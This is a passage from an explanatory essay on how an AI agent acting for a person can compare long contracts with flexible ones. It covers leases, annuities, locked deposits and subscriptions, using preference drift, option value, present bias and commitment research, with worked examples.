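She has also just moved in with her partner. If they are joint tenants, notice from either of them can end the tenancy for both, so she could lose the flat if they separate, even if she still wants it. The agent should mention this before they sign together.

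The Act doesn't cover lodgers who share a home with their landlord, tenants who pay more than £100,000 a year, or students in many purpose-built blocks. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own rules.

Fixed leases are still normal in the United States, where the cost of leaving depends heavily on the state. Suppose she rents for $2,000 a month and leaves a year early, and the landlord could find a new tenant at the same rent in two months. New York requires landlords to make a reasonable effort to re-let the flat, so she would owe about $4,000. Florida allows a landlord to leave the flat empty and claim the rent as it falls due, which could come to $24,000.

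Florida also lets a landlord and tenant include an early-exit fee of up to two months' rent in the lease. A tenant who accepts that option could leave for $4,000 if she gives the required notice. An agent in Florida should therefore ask for it before signing, when the landlord still wants a tenant, because the landlord has little reason to agree once she wants to leave.

Subletting can reduce the cost further. In New York, tenants in buildings with four or more homes have a right to ask to sublet, and the landlord can't unreasonably refuse. If she goes abroad for a year and finds someone to pay $1,800 of her $2,000 rent, keeping the lease costs her $2,400, and she has a flat to come back to.

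### Leaving a savings or investment product

The charge for withdrawing a deposit early can exceed the interest earned so far. Suppose a saver puts $10,000 into a three-year deposit at 4%, and the bank charges 180 days' interest, about $197, for early withdrawal. After 90 days she has earned about $99. If she withdraws then, and the bank can take the rest of the charge from her original $10,000, she gets back about $9,901. The agent should check whether the contract allows this, because if it does, "you may lose some interest" would be a misleading summary.

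Annuities, insurance contracts that people often use to save for retirement income, can tie up money for much longer. Many American annuities have a surrender charge, which is a percentage of the money withdrawn. A typical charge starts at 7% in the first year and drops by one point a year. On that schedule, someone who withdraws $50,000 in the third year pays 5%, or $2,500. Many contracts let her withdraw up to 10% a year without a charge, which would reduce the bill to $2,250.

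Leaving can cost her more than the surrender schedule shows. If she is under 59½, she may owe a 10% federal tax on the taxable part of the withdrawal, on top of income tax. Moving to a different annuity can also start a new surrender period, so an agent that switches her every few years to whichever product pays slightly more might keep her in a surrender period permanently.

American annuity buyers get a free-look period, during which they can return the contract. States set its length, and with some annuities the buyer gets back the current value of the investment instead of what she paid. Like other cooling-off rights, the free look ends long before most changes of mind would happen. A saver who wants her money in year three to buy a house can withdraw it only on the terms of the surrender schedule.

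The law partly makes up for this by regulating the person who recommends the product. In the United States, investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty to act in their best interest and not put the adviser's own interest first. Brokers may recommend only what they reasonably believe is in the customer's best interest. For variable annuities, whose value depends on investments, the brokers' regulator FINRA also requires brokers to have reason to believe the customer knows about the surrender period and charge. They must also try to find out when she will need the money.

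Whether the company behind an AI agent owes her this care depends on whether it is registered as an adviser or broker and whether what the agent does counts as a recommendation. The agent can meet the standard even if the company has no duty to. Before it buys a product with a seven-year surrender schedule, it should ask what she might need the money for during those years and show her the surrender charge for each year.

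## Comparing a long term with a flexible one

Once an agent knows how likely its principal is to lose interest and what leaving would cost, it can compare a long contract with a more flexible one. Suppose a language course costs $50 a month, or $480 for a year paid in advance, which is $40 a month. The lessons are worth $60 a month to the principal while she wants them. If she wanted them all year, the annual plan would give her lessons worth $720 to her for $480.

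But her drift rate is 8% a month, so she can expect to want the lessons for only 7.9 of the twelve months. That makes a year of lessons worth about $474 to her, less than the $480 she pays even if she loses interest. On the monthly plan she can stop paying when she loses interest, so she can expect to gain $10 a month for 7.9 months, or $79.

### The comparison formula

The agent has to set what she saves on the long contract while she wants it against what she pays if she leaves early:

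Saving = Σ dᵗ × S(t) × (F − L), for t = 0 to T − 1

Exit bill = Σ dᵗ × [S(t − 1) − S(t)] × X(t), for t = 1 to T − 1

The long contract is cheaper if the saving is larger than the exit bill.

- T is the length of the long contract in periods, such as months or years.
- F is the flexible price per period, and L is the price per period on the long contract.
- S(t) is the chance that she still wants the thing after t periods, from the survival curve.
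- S(t − 1) − S(t) is the chance that she loses interest in the period just before that point.
- X(t) is what it costs to leave after t periods, or to see the contract out if that is cheaper.
- d is 1 / (1 + r), where r is her time discount rate, the rate at which she values later money less than money now.

The comparison leaves out the value of the lessons because she gets the same lessons on either plan for as long as she wants them. The agent needs that value only to check that the better plan beats buying nothing. If the lessons were worth $48 a month to her, the monthly plan would cost more than it gave her. She could expect only $379 of lessons from the annual plan, which would cost $480, even though its price of $40 a month is below $48.

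Discounting has little effect over a year. At 5% a year, it lowers the expected cost of the monthly plan from $395 to $388. The examples below leave it out except where it makes a significant difference.

### Counting drift only once

Drift and discounting both shrink later benefits, but an agent shouldn't merge them into one high discount rate, because drift doesn't reduce the payments owed. If she owed the $480 in twelve instalments and the agent multiplied each one by her chance of still wanting the lessons, the contract would appear to cost $316, even though she would owe all $480.

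An agent can also count drift twice in the benefits, for instance by lowering the value of the lessons because she may tire of them and then multiplying that value by S(t). At 8% drift a month, counting it twice reduces the expected months from 7.9 to 5.6.

The agent can also double count, less obviously, by inferring her discount rate from her behaviour. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a law paper, distinguishes people who discount the future because it is uncertain from people who give in to temptation. If they understand their own situation, people in the first group will pay to keep their options open, while those in the second will pay to bind themselves. Someone who turns down a cheap two-year deal may therefore be patient but unsure what she will want. If the agent reads her refusal as impatience and then adds a drift rate, it counts her doubts twice. It is safer to base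 r on the interest she could earn on savings or pays on her debts.

### A subscription

On the monthly plan, she is certain to pay for the first month, has a 92% chance of paying for the second, a 0.92² chance of paying for the third, and so on. The twelve probabilities add up to 7.9, so the plan costs her about $395 on average, $85 less than the annual plan. She should pay monthly even though each month costs her 25% more.

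The two plans cost the same at a drift rate of about 4.2% a month. At 2%, she would want the lessons for 10.8 months and pay $538 on the monthly plan, so the annual plan would save her $58. The agent only needs to know whether her drift rate is above or below roughly 4%.

All this assumes that she cancels as soon as she loses interest. People often cancel late, and every month of delay adds to the cost of the monthly plan.

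| Delay in cancelling | Expected cost of the monthly plan over the year |
|---|---|
| None | $395 |
| Two months | $454 |
| Three months | $480 |
| Four months | $504 |

With a three-month delay, the two plans cost within a few cents of each other. With a four-month delay, the annual plan is $24 cheaper. So the annual plan may be right for a forgetful person but wrong if she has an agent that notices when she stops using the course.

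The annual plan has a similar risk. There is a 63% chance that she will no longer want the lessons when the year ends, and if the plan renews automatically and nobody cancels it, she pays another $480. A person who takes four months to cancel a monthly plan may well miss an annual deadline too, and the renewal charge would far exceed the $24 advantage.

### A lease

The 27-year-old woman is choosing a flat in an American city. She can sign for three years at $1,900 a month, with a $5,700 fee for leaving early, or rent one year at a time for $2,000 a month. We assume for now that she would leave only at the end of a year.

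The long lease saves her $1,200 for each year she stays. With a 25% chance of leaving at the end of each year, she can expect to stay for 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625, or about 2.3 years, and save $2,775. The chance that she leaves before the third year is 44%, so the expected exit bill is $2,494. On average, the long lease therefore leaves her about $280 better off. With a 30% chance of leaving each year, it leaves her worse off by about the same amount, and at 27.5% the two options cost the same.

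Both the exit fee and the market rent can move that point a long way. The table shows how much she gains or loses by taking the long lease instead of yearly terms. In the last column, the yearly rent rises 3% at each renewal while the long lease stays at $1,900.

| Chance of leaving each year | As offered | Exit fee of $3,800 | Yearly rent rises 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +$880 | +$1,560 | +$2,390 |
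| 25% | +$280 | +$1,110 | +$1,640 |
| 30% | −$280 | +$690 | +$940 |
| 40% | −$1,300 | −$80 | −$340 |

Taking one month's rent off the exit fee raises the break-even chance of leaving from 27.5% to about 39%, and accounting for the rent rises puts it at about 37%. If the yearly rent instead fell by 3% at each renewal, the long lease would lose her about $1,060 even at a 25% chance of leaving.

The agent earlier estimated a 50% to 70% chance that she will want to leave by 29. Spread evenly over two years, that is a 29% to 45% chance each year. On the terms offered, the yearly lease is therefore better by $200 to $1,770. For an average tenant, who has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year, the long lease would be better by $880.

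The long lease saves her $3,600 if she stays all three years, but she ends up $4,500 worse off if she leaves after one year and $3,300 worse off if she leaves after two. With a 25% chance of leaving each year, her expected gain is $280, which is poor compensation for that risk if she would have to borrow the exit fee.

A short contract with no early exit can be less flexible than a long one with a modest exit fee, which the calculation does not include. If she wants to move four months into a yearly lease, she may owe rent for the remaining eight months, or $16,000, unless the landlord finds another tenant. She could leave the long lease for $5,700.

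With yearly terms, the landlord can also decide each year whether to renew. Suppose there is a 10% chance at each renewal that he wants the flat back while she still wants to stay, and that moving would cost her $3,000. If her own chance of leaving is 30%, this adds about $360 to the expected cost of yearly terms, which makes the long lease slightly better.

Seko, Sumita and Yoshida (2012) argue in *Downward-Sloping Term Structure of Lease Rates* that, in a market without frictions, a lease the tenant can cancel must start at a higher rent. If market rents fall, she can threaten to leave and get a reduction, but the landlord can't use the same threat to get an increase when they rise. Residential leases in Japan didn't fit this prediction. A later paper, *The Rent Term Premium for Cancellable Leases*, offers an explanation: finding a tenant costs the landlord money, so he may accept less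 rent from one he expects to keep for longer. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that the market has priced the right to leave correctly, because it sometimes costs the tenant less than it is worth.

### A locked deposit

A saver has $20,000. She can put it in a five-year deposit that pays 4.5% a year and charges $900 for early withdrawal, or in an ordinary savings account that pays 3.8% a year and has no withdrawal charge. After five years the deposit would be worth $24,924 and the account $24,100, so locking the money up would earn her $824 more.

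If she withdraws after two years, she gets $20,941 from the deposit after the charge, which is $608 less than the $21,549 she would get from the account. Let p be the chance that she withdraws then rather than waiting for the end. Locking has the higher expected value if (1 − p) × 824 is more than p × 608, which is true when p is below about 57%. Discounting both amounts to today at 3.8% a year lowers that threshold to about 55%, because the gain comes three years later than the loss.

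The cost also depends on when she withdraws. A withdrawal after one year costs her $760, and one after four years costs $267. Any early withdrawal leaves her worse off than the account would have, because the extra interest never reaches $900 within the term.

The weakest assumption is that the account will keep paying 3.8%. If its rate drops to 3% after the first year, locking is the better choice unless the chance of a two-year withdrawal is above about 78%. If rates rise, the comparison shifts toward the flexible account. An agent should forecast rates separately from preference drift, because a saver who is certain to leave her money alone can still pick the wrong product.

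Most savers are probably well below 57%, so an agent that avoided every exit charge would cost them money.

### Why a choice is worth something

The flexible plans above cost more per month but were sometimes still the better choice. Economists have explained why in two fairly separate lines of research, one on tastes and one on irreversible investments.

The work on tastes starts with *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), which studies how people choose between menus when they will pick one item later. Someone who knows her tastes values a menu as much as its best item. If she prefers the flat to the house, a menu with both is worth as much to her as the flat alone. Someone with a preference for flexibility never minds having more on the menu, and she may strictly prefer a menu with both to either one alone. Kreps proved that such a person behaves as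 if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

With probabilities attached, the value of menu A is:

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s), taking the best x in A for each s

Here s is a taste she may end up with, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is what item x would be worth to her with that taste. Suppose she is equally likely to become a city person, who values the flat at 10 and the house at 4, or a gardener, who values the flat at 3 and the house at 9. Committing to either home now is worth 6.5 on average. Choosing later is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9, or 9.5. The difference of 3 is the option value, which is the value of waiting to decide until more is known about what she wants.

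An agent can't infer the probabilities of her future tastes just from how much she values flexibility, because a small chance of strongly wanting a garden can produce the same choices as a larger chance of mildly wanting one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, could infer more by letting people choose from a richer set of menus, and also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, showed that choices over time can in principle reveal both a person's beliefs about her future tastes and how much she discounts the future. In their model, a stronger preference for flexibility corresponds to more spread-out beliefs. These theorems assume a complete and consistent set of choices, which no real agent has, so an agent still needs another source for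 its forecast of how her preferences will change.

### What makes waiting worthwhile

The other line of work began with Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. They considered decisions that nobody can undo, such as cutting down public forest for a ring road around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. Using the average leaves out the planner's ability to wait for new information before deciding.

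Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. With interest at 10%, building now is worth $1,100 − $800, or $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm should therefore wait, though it should build now if this were its only chance.

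Pindyck compares the firm's opportunity to build the factory to a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a set price. Building the factory uses up the firm's option. Economists call such opportunities real options.

In the same example, if the firm waited a year and then built regardless of the price, the investment would be worth only $273, so the delay by itself costs $27. Learning the price before deciding adds $114, and the net gain from waiting is $86. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, points out that environmental economists and financial economists use similar names for these two quantities. Environmental economists measure the value of learning if one waits, here $114, while financial economists measure the net advantage of waiting, here $86. An agent that used the larger figure without subtracting the cost of delay would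 wait too often.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that one should commit only when the loss from waiting exceeds the value of the information gained. Pindyck's firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the year's lost income then outweighs the risk of a low price.

The same result holds for most contracts, which a person either signs or doesn't. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in a straight line. Later economists found exceptions when the decision is how much to commit, as when a saver chooses how much money to lock up. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the real exceptions are rather special and probably don't matter much in practice.

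An agent shouldn't add a separate option value to the comparison formula. The formula already counts the flexible payments only until she loses interest, and most of the option value comes from being able to stop paying then. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) makes the same point about public projects, where the value of waiting results from a proper analysis and isn't a separate benefit to add to it.

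Allowing for future information may also matter less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which allowing for future information justified more conservation, but valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly had a much larger effect. However, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, respondents put a very high price on being able to wait a year and learn more. For a phone contract, I expect that using an accurate exit cost would change more decisions than any refinement of the theory.

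### When uncertainty adds nothing

Uncertainty about her tastes raises option value because she can take the good outcomes and decline the bad ones. Suppose a gym costs $40 a month, and next year a month there is equally likely to be worth $80 or $20 to her. If she commits now, she gains $40 or loses $20, an average gain of $10. If she can decide next year, she gains $40 or nothing, an average of $20, so being able to wait is worth $10 a month.

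Now suppose the month will be worth either $55 or $45. The average is still $50, but she would stay in both cases, so being free to leave is worth nothing. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a general version of this for companies deciding when to adopt AI. If uncertainty grows but the average stays the same, the value of committing now doesn't change, and the value of waiting rises only if some of the possible outcomes would change the later decision. An agent that is very unsure how much she will enjoy her broadband doesn't need to choose a flexible contract if she would keep the service even in the worst case.

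Drift that she can predict doesn't create option value either. A student who knows she will leave town in month 21 needs a 21-month lease, and she would waste money by paying extra for the right to leave at any time.

Waiting also doesn't help if she learns nothing from it. Fisher and Hanemann discuss cases where the commitment itself produces the information, such as an oil company having to drill to find out whether there is oil. Someone who has always lived in a suburb won't find out whether she likes city life by spending another year there. That strengthens the case for some commitment, but not necessarily a large one, since the company can start with an exploratory well and she can start with a month's sublet.

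Tewari calls this kind of limited trial a pilot, and finds that it beats waiting only when the information it provides is worth more than the trial costs. A month's sublet could easily be worth it before a three-year lease, but a trial would hardly be worth it for a $10 subscription, which the user might as well just buy.

### Why "always keep options open" is a bad rule

An agent that keeps every option open because nobody can be sure what a person will want can waste that person's money. In the worked cases, this would cost the language student with a 2% drift rate $58 a year, the average tenant $880 over three years, and the saver who never touches her money $824 over five years.

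People already give up too much to keep their options open. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, gave players of a computer game 100 clicks to spend in three rooms. Each click inside a room earned a few cents, and moving to another room used up a click. All three rooms paid the same on average, so the best strategy was to stay in one. For some players, a room's door shrank and vanished after 15 clicks without a visit. These players switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 for players whose doors stayed open, and switching cost them 14% of their possible earnings instead of 8%.

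Some of that switching could have been sensible exploration, because these players didn't know what the rooms paid. But in another version, telling players that the rooms paid the same on average, or letting them practise first, did not remove the effect of the vanishing doors. Shin and Ariely think people hate to lose an option more than they value having it. A gym that offers to "pause" a membership for $10 a month appeals to this dislike of losing options. After six months, the member has spent $60, which is what it would have cost her to rejoin.

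Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, found the same effect in a casino version of the game, but think it less foolish. They told players that the machines in one casino paid less the longer someone used them, and that those in another paid more. Players switched more often when they expected their machine to get worse, although the payoffs hadn't changed. Keeping alternatives available makes sense when the current choice gets worse with use, but when choices improve with use, switching between them prevents any from getting good. By that logic, an agent should pay more for flexibility on a streaming service than on piano lessons or a neighbourhood where its principal is making friends.

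AI researchers call having open options "empowerment", and they often measure it by how strongly a person's actions influence the situations she can reach. Kanwal and Tran's limit on uncertain systems relies on this idea. The limit is a reasonable precaution, but the number of options a person has is a poor measure of what they are worth to her. Ten cancellable gym memberships would give her more options than one, but she would have to pay for all ten every month.

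*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses simple models in which a robot that only maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as it could. A robot with the paper's alternative objective, which accounts for human mistakes, offers fewer. It also makes binding commitments about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Contracts can also help people plan. A three-year lease binds the landlord as well as the tenant, who may not want to enrol a child in the local school without that security.

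### Ways to buy flexibility

An agent can often ask for a long contract with one term changed, rather than just choosing between the long contract and the short one. The comparison formula gives the most that the change is worth.

A break clause lets her end the contract on a set date without the usual exit fee. If the three-year lease let her leave free at the end of either of the first two years, the clause would save her the whole expected exit bill. With a 25% chance of leaving each year, that is $2,494, or about $90 for each month she expects to stay. She should be willing to pay up to $1,990 a month for the lease with the clause. With a 10% chance of leaving each year, the clause is worth only about $33 a month. The agent should also check the notice period, because a clause that needs six months' notice requires her to decide six months before the break date.

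She could also take a shorter first term with a right to renew at a fixed rent. Suppose the landlord offers two years at $1,920 a month, with the same exit fee during that term and a right to a third year at the same rent. If her chance of leaving is 30% a year, this option costs her about $390 less on average than yearly terms, while the three-year lease costs her $280 more than yearly terms. She pays $20 a month more than under the three-year lease, but she can leave at the end of the second year without an exit fee and is still protected against a rent rise.

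Staged commitment suits things that people tend to abandon early. Say the drift rate for the language course is 15% a month for the first three months, while the novelty wears off, and 2% after that. Over fifteen months, the monthly plan would cost her about $459 on average. Buying the annual plan first, then paying monthly for as long as she still wanted lessons, would cost $555. Paying monthly for three months, then buying the annual plan if she was still interested, would cost $423. The agent would have to check that the annual price will still be available in month four, because a seller who expects buyers to wait may offer the discount only on the first day.

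A saver can commit only part of her money. If she thinks she may need $5,000 for a car, she can keep that much in the free-access account and lock up the other $15,000. At the earlier rates, this costs her about $206 over five years compared with locking up all $20,000, but it saves her a $900 charge if she buys the car.

Some contracts let her change what she gets without leaving. A gym membership that is valid at every branch is still useful if she moves across town, and some phone contracts let her switch to a cheaper plan. Tewari's model includes a measure of similar flexibility for companies, which is how much of the future progress in AI a company can still use after committing to a system. These contracts protect her only against the changes they cover, so the gym membership won't help if she no longer wants to go to a gym.

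Transfer rights let someone else take over the contract. If she has a 60% chance of finding a tenant to take over the lease at no cost to her, the expected cost of leaving drops from $5,700 to $2,280. With a 30% chance that she leaves, the long lease is then better by about $1,470. The agent should be careful with the 60% estimate because it depends on the rental market. A replacement is easy to find if rents have risen and her lease has become a bargain, but few people will want to take over a lease at the old price if rents have fallen, so that is when she is most likely to have to pay the fee herself.

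## When the principal is better off bound

Most buyers lose nothing by having one more option, because they can ignore it. But a saver who wants a withdrawal charge to stop her from spending the money would be worse off in an account with the same interest rate and no charge.

A long commitment can also help people who have no trouble sticking to a plan, by fixing the price or securing their home. A tenant who knows she can stay for three years can put up shelves and get to know the neighbours. An agent can count those benefits by asking what they are worth to her. Judging when someone needs protection from her own later choices is harder.

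### Present bias

Present bias is the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits, which makes them depart from their own plans. Unlike projection bias, it can lead a person astray even if she knows exactly how she will feel in June. Economists usually write the value she puts on a plan as:

U = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

- u₀ is the benefit she gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the benefits one, two or more periods later.
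- δ is the ordinary discount factor, written d in the earlier comparison formula.
- β is the present-bias factor, a number above 0 and up to 1, which shrinks everything that isn't immediate. At 1 she has no present bias.

Suppose a saver has $1,000 that she could spend on a holiday in June or save for a house she hopes to buy the next year. The holiday is worth 100 points to her and the house money 140. Her β is 0.6 and her δ is 1. In January both benefits lie ahead, so she values the holiday at 60 and the house money at 84, and she plans to save. In June the holiday is immediate and worth the full 100, while the house money is still worth 84, so she books the holiday. Her tastes haven't changed, since the holiday was worth 100 points and the house money 140 in both months, before discounting.

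The economist Robert Strotz described two remedies in 1955. One is precommitment, or restricting one's later choices so that a later self can't undo a plan. The other is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. If the saver can't lock the $1,000 away, she won't follow a plan to leave it in her current account until next year. She should assume the money will be gone, and her agent shouldn't sign anything that depends on it.

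A withdrawal charge protects her only if it is large enough. A 10% charge cuts the value of the holiday to 90 points, still more than the 84 she puts on the house money in June, so she goes on holiday and pays the charge as well. A 20% charge cuts it to 80, and she leaves the money alone. Judged by her January plan, the 20% charge leaves her 40 points better off than no charge, and the 10% charge leaves her 10 points worse off. In January she may still think 10% is enough if she overrates her self-control. If she believes her β is 0.68, for example, she expects to value the house money at 95 points in June, which is more than the 90 for the holiday.

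The larger charge costs her more if she needs the money in June, say for a medical bill. She then loses 20 points and gets no benefit. If she would otherwise be sure to spend the money on the holiday, the 20% charge is still worth having unless the chance of a real need is above two-thirds.

### What happened when banks offered locks

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would choose to lock up their savings when doing so earned them nothing extra. A rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that paid the same 4% interest as its normal one. The client set a target date or amount and couldn't withdraw anything before reaching it. Of the 710 clients, 202 opened the account.

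A year later, clients offered the lock, including those who refused it, had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than a control group. That was about 81% of their starting balance, although the estimate is imprecise. The bank also visited a third group to encourage saving without offering the lock. The difference in average balances between this group and the clients offered the lock was too noisy to be conclusive, but those offered the lock were clearly more likely to have increased their savings.

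Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked the clients whether they would rather have 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 26% preferred the smaller sum in the first question but the larger sum in the second. The formula predicts this for anyone with a β below about two-thirds. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account. Among men, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

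Half of the accounts never received a second deposit, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year. But clients kept the money locked up in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their target date. Some may not have bothered to move it. Still, this is a good sign that they didn't resent the lock once they could withdraw the money.

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) studied a stricter contract at another Philippine bank. Customers promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them, which went to charity. John offered the contract to a random half of 913 people in low-income areas, and 27% of those offered it signed. By the date each person had set for reaching their goal, the half offered the contract, including those who declined, had saved an average of 429 pesos more than a control group. This was almost three times the effect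 of an account that only restricted withdrawals.

Despite that average, 55% of the customers who signed defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most customers either quit right after the opening deposit or finished the whole plan. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would have stopped people at all stages. John thinks that many chose a penalty too small to keep them saving, like the saver with the 10% charge. Customers who were more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign, chose larger penalties if they did, and defaulted less.

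Low success rates are common in the other studies that John collected.

| Commitment | Share of signers who kept it | What the others lost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular deposits, with a self-chosen penalty | 45% | 150 to 300 pesos |
| Passing a nicotine test after six months | 34% | The savings they had staked |
| A bet on losing weight | 20% | $143 on average |
| Never going 14 days without a gym visit | 63% | $58 on average |

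John points out that someone who fails may still have gained by trying. For example, a smoker who cuts down and then fails the test is probably healthier. Even so, an agent shouldn't recommend a penalty contract just because such contracts raise average savings. It should check whether this person kept her earlier commitments and how large the penalties for breaking them were.

The most successful scheme, *Save More Tomorrow*, has no penalty. It is a pension plan, designed by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, in which employees agree in advance to save part of each future pay rise and can leave whenever they like. *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* (Benartzi and Thaler, 2013) reports that 78% of those offered the plan at the first company joined, and that their saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in just under four years. Their take-home pay never fell, because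 the extra saving came out of the rises. Inertia kept these employees saving, just as it leads people to go on paying for gyms they no longer visit.

The first company didn't assign employees to the plan at random, so some of those who joined might have saved more anyway. But the rise in saving is very large, and the method suits an AI agent. The agent can schedule the transfers and let savers opt out, so that those whose plans really change lose nothing. An agent should try this method before it recommends a penalty.

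### Gym contracts and confused demand

A flat gym fee looks like a mild form of precommitment. Once a member has paid for the month, each visit is free, so she has one less excuse to stay at home. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), examined three years of records for 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a flat fee of over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. The average member could have saved $600 over the whole membership.

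The fee is a weak commitment because the member loses the same money whether or not she goes. Under the 14-day pledge in the table, she loses something only if she stays away, so she has a reason to go.

The flexible contract didn't save these members money either. Those who paid monthly and could cancel at any time were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a year. When they did leave, more than two months had typically passed since their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the best explanation, because people expect to go more often than they do and to cancel sooner than they do. They also consider other explanations, including pressure from sales staff. An agent that cancels promptly would prevent the late cancellations, but people would still overestimate how often they will go.

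People can also be confused when they ask for commitment. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, ran an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. Some contracts rewarded people only if they went often, and others only if they stayed away. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, though nobody with a clear plan should want both. The contracts increased exercise, but people who learned more about their own inconsistency wanted the contracts less, which fits John's finding about the savers who stayed away.

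This weakens a test proposed by *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, which would offer people a binding option and a flexible one, and treat a preference for the binding one as a sign of temptation. The paper notes that people who don't recognise their problem will pay for neither. Carrera and colleagues' results suggest that some people who choose to be bound don't have the problem. An agent can catch some of these cases by asking the principal what would go wrong without the lock, and when that last happened.

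### Liking what cannot be changed

People may also be happier with a choice when it is final. In one of three studies in *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), Harvard students ranked nine art posters and then chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home. The experimenter told some of them that they could swap within a month and others that the choice was final. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster 0.71 places higher on average than they had before, while the others ranked theirs about the same. Students who only predicted their reactions expected no such difference. When the researchers described both versions to another group, 66% preferred the one that allowed a swap.

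Gilbert and Ebert think that people look for the good side of things they can't change and keep judging things they can. But only 29 students actually lived with a poster, and one of the other studies, on photographs, was just as small.

Later work supports the finding, with an important exception. Rebecca Shiner repeated the poster study in 2015, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*. People who usually settle for something good enough were happier with a final choice, as in the original, but people who search hard for the best option were happier when they could swap. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, calls the evidence for lower satisfaction after reversible choices unequivocal, which is too strong given Shiner's result for people who search for the best option. There seems to be no large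 preregistered replication of the original study.

*Keeping one's options open* reports experiments in which people who had made a reversible choice had less working memory to spare and felt more regret, apparently because they kept thinking about the options. If so, an agent might help by keeping track of a tenant's right to leave, so that she knows it exists but doesn't have to reconsider her flat every week. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would give her the benefits of both a reversible choice and a binding one.

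None of this justifies committing someone to a three-year lease just to make her more content. Liking a poster slightly less is a small loss compared with paying months of rent on a flat she has left. If the terms are otherwise similar, the agent can reasonably choose the option that can't be changed later for someone who is easily satisfied.

### The nobleman who asks to be released

So far the saver's later wish has been a lapse from a plan she still endorses. Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman instead fears that his ideals will fade. He will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants, so he signs a document that gives it away and that only his wife can revoke. As Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells the story, he asks her to regard any later husband who wants the land back as a "corrupted later self" and to refuse him. Years later, when his ideals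 have faded, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She replies that the man she promised no longer exists, so nobody can release her.

She has a good practical argument for refusing. He foresaw this request and told her how to respond. The promise was meant only for the day he asked her to break it, so if she gives in, it was worthless from the start. A lock on savings is equally worthless if the saver's agent opens it whenever she asks. If agents always gave in, nobody could use one to keep to a plan.

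The older man can use Parfit's theory in reply. Parfit (1973) argues that what matters between a person's earlier and later selves is how strongly memories, intentions and lasting traits connect them. The weaker the connection, the less binding past commitments are. If the older man is barely connected to the idealist who signed, it is unclear why the idealist should get to give away the older man's land. The older man also knows things the idealist could only guess at, such as what it is like to run the estates, and he is the one who has to live without the estates.

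So the idea that he has become someone else helps both sides, because it means that he can't release his wife from the promise, but also that the promise has less of a claim on him. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) objects that the case is more complex than Parfit allows, and that his view may be much harder to live by. An agent would face this difficulty immediately. If a change of ideals ended a person, then every time the principal changed her mind about something important, the agent would have to work out whether she was still the same principal.

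The wife also has stronger reasons to refuse than an agent would. The peasants stood to gain from her refusal, and she had made a promise herself. A locked deposit is supposed to benefit only the saver. If the saver has really given up on buying a house, holding her to the lock benefits nobody, except perhaps the bank. An agent should therefore help her resist the temptation she asked it to guard against, but help her end the commitment if she has really changed. Someone who wants to be bound even against a real change, as the nobleman did, should use a legal document and a person she trusts, because an agent has no good reason of its own to refuse to release her.

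### Telling temptation from a real change

Suppose the saver asks her agent in June to withdraw the $1,000 for the holiday. The agent can ask whether she would still want the money if it arrived in a month. If she is only tempted, she prefers to save, because the delay makes the holiday a future benefit again, worth 60 points to her against 84 for the savings. If she no longer wants a house, and the savings are now worth only 90 points to her, or 54 after discounting, she still asks for the money. With a waiting period that she agreed to in January, she faces the same choice in practice, and the agent can also see how long the new wish lasts.

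The agent should also ask the principal whether she still wants the change at a calm moment, away from whatever prompted the request. It might ask a gym member who wants to cancel after a cold, crowded evening again the next morning, and a saver who wants to withdraw money for a travel sale again after the sale ends. If she still wants the change each time, without the original trigger, it is probably not a passing temptation.

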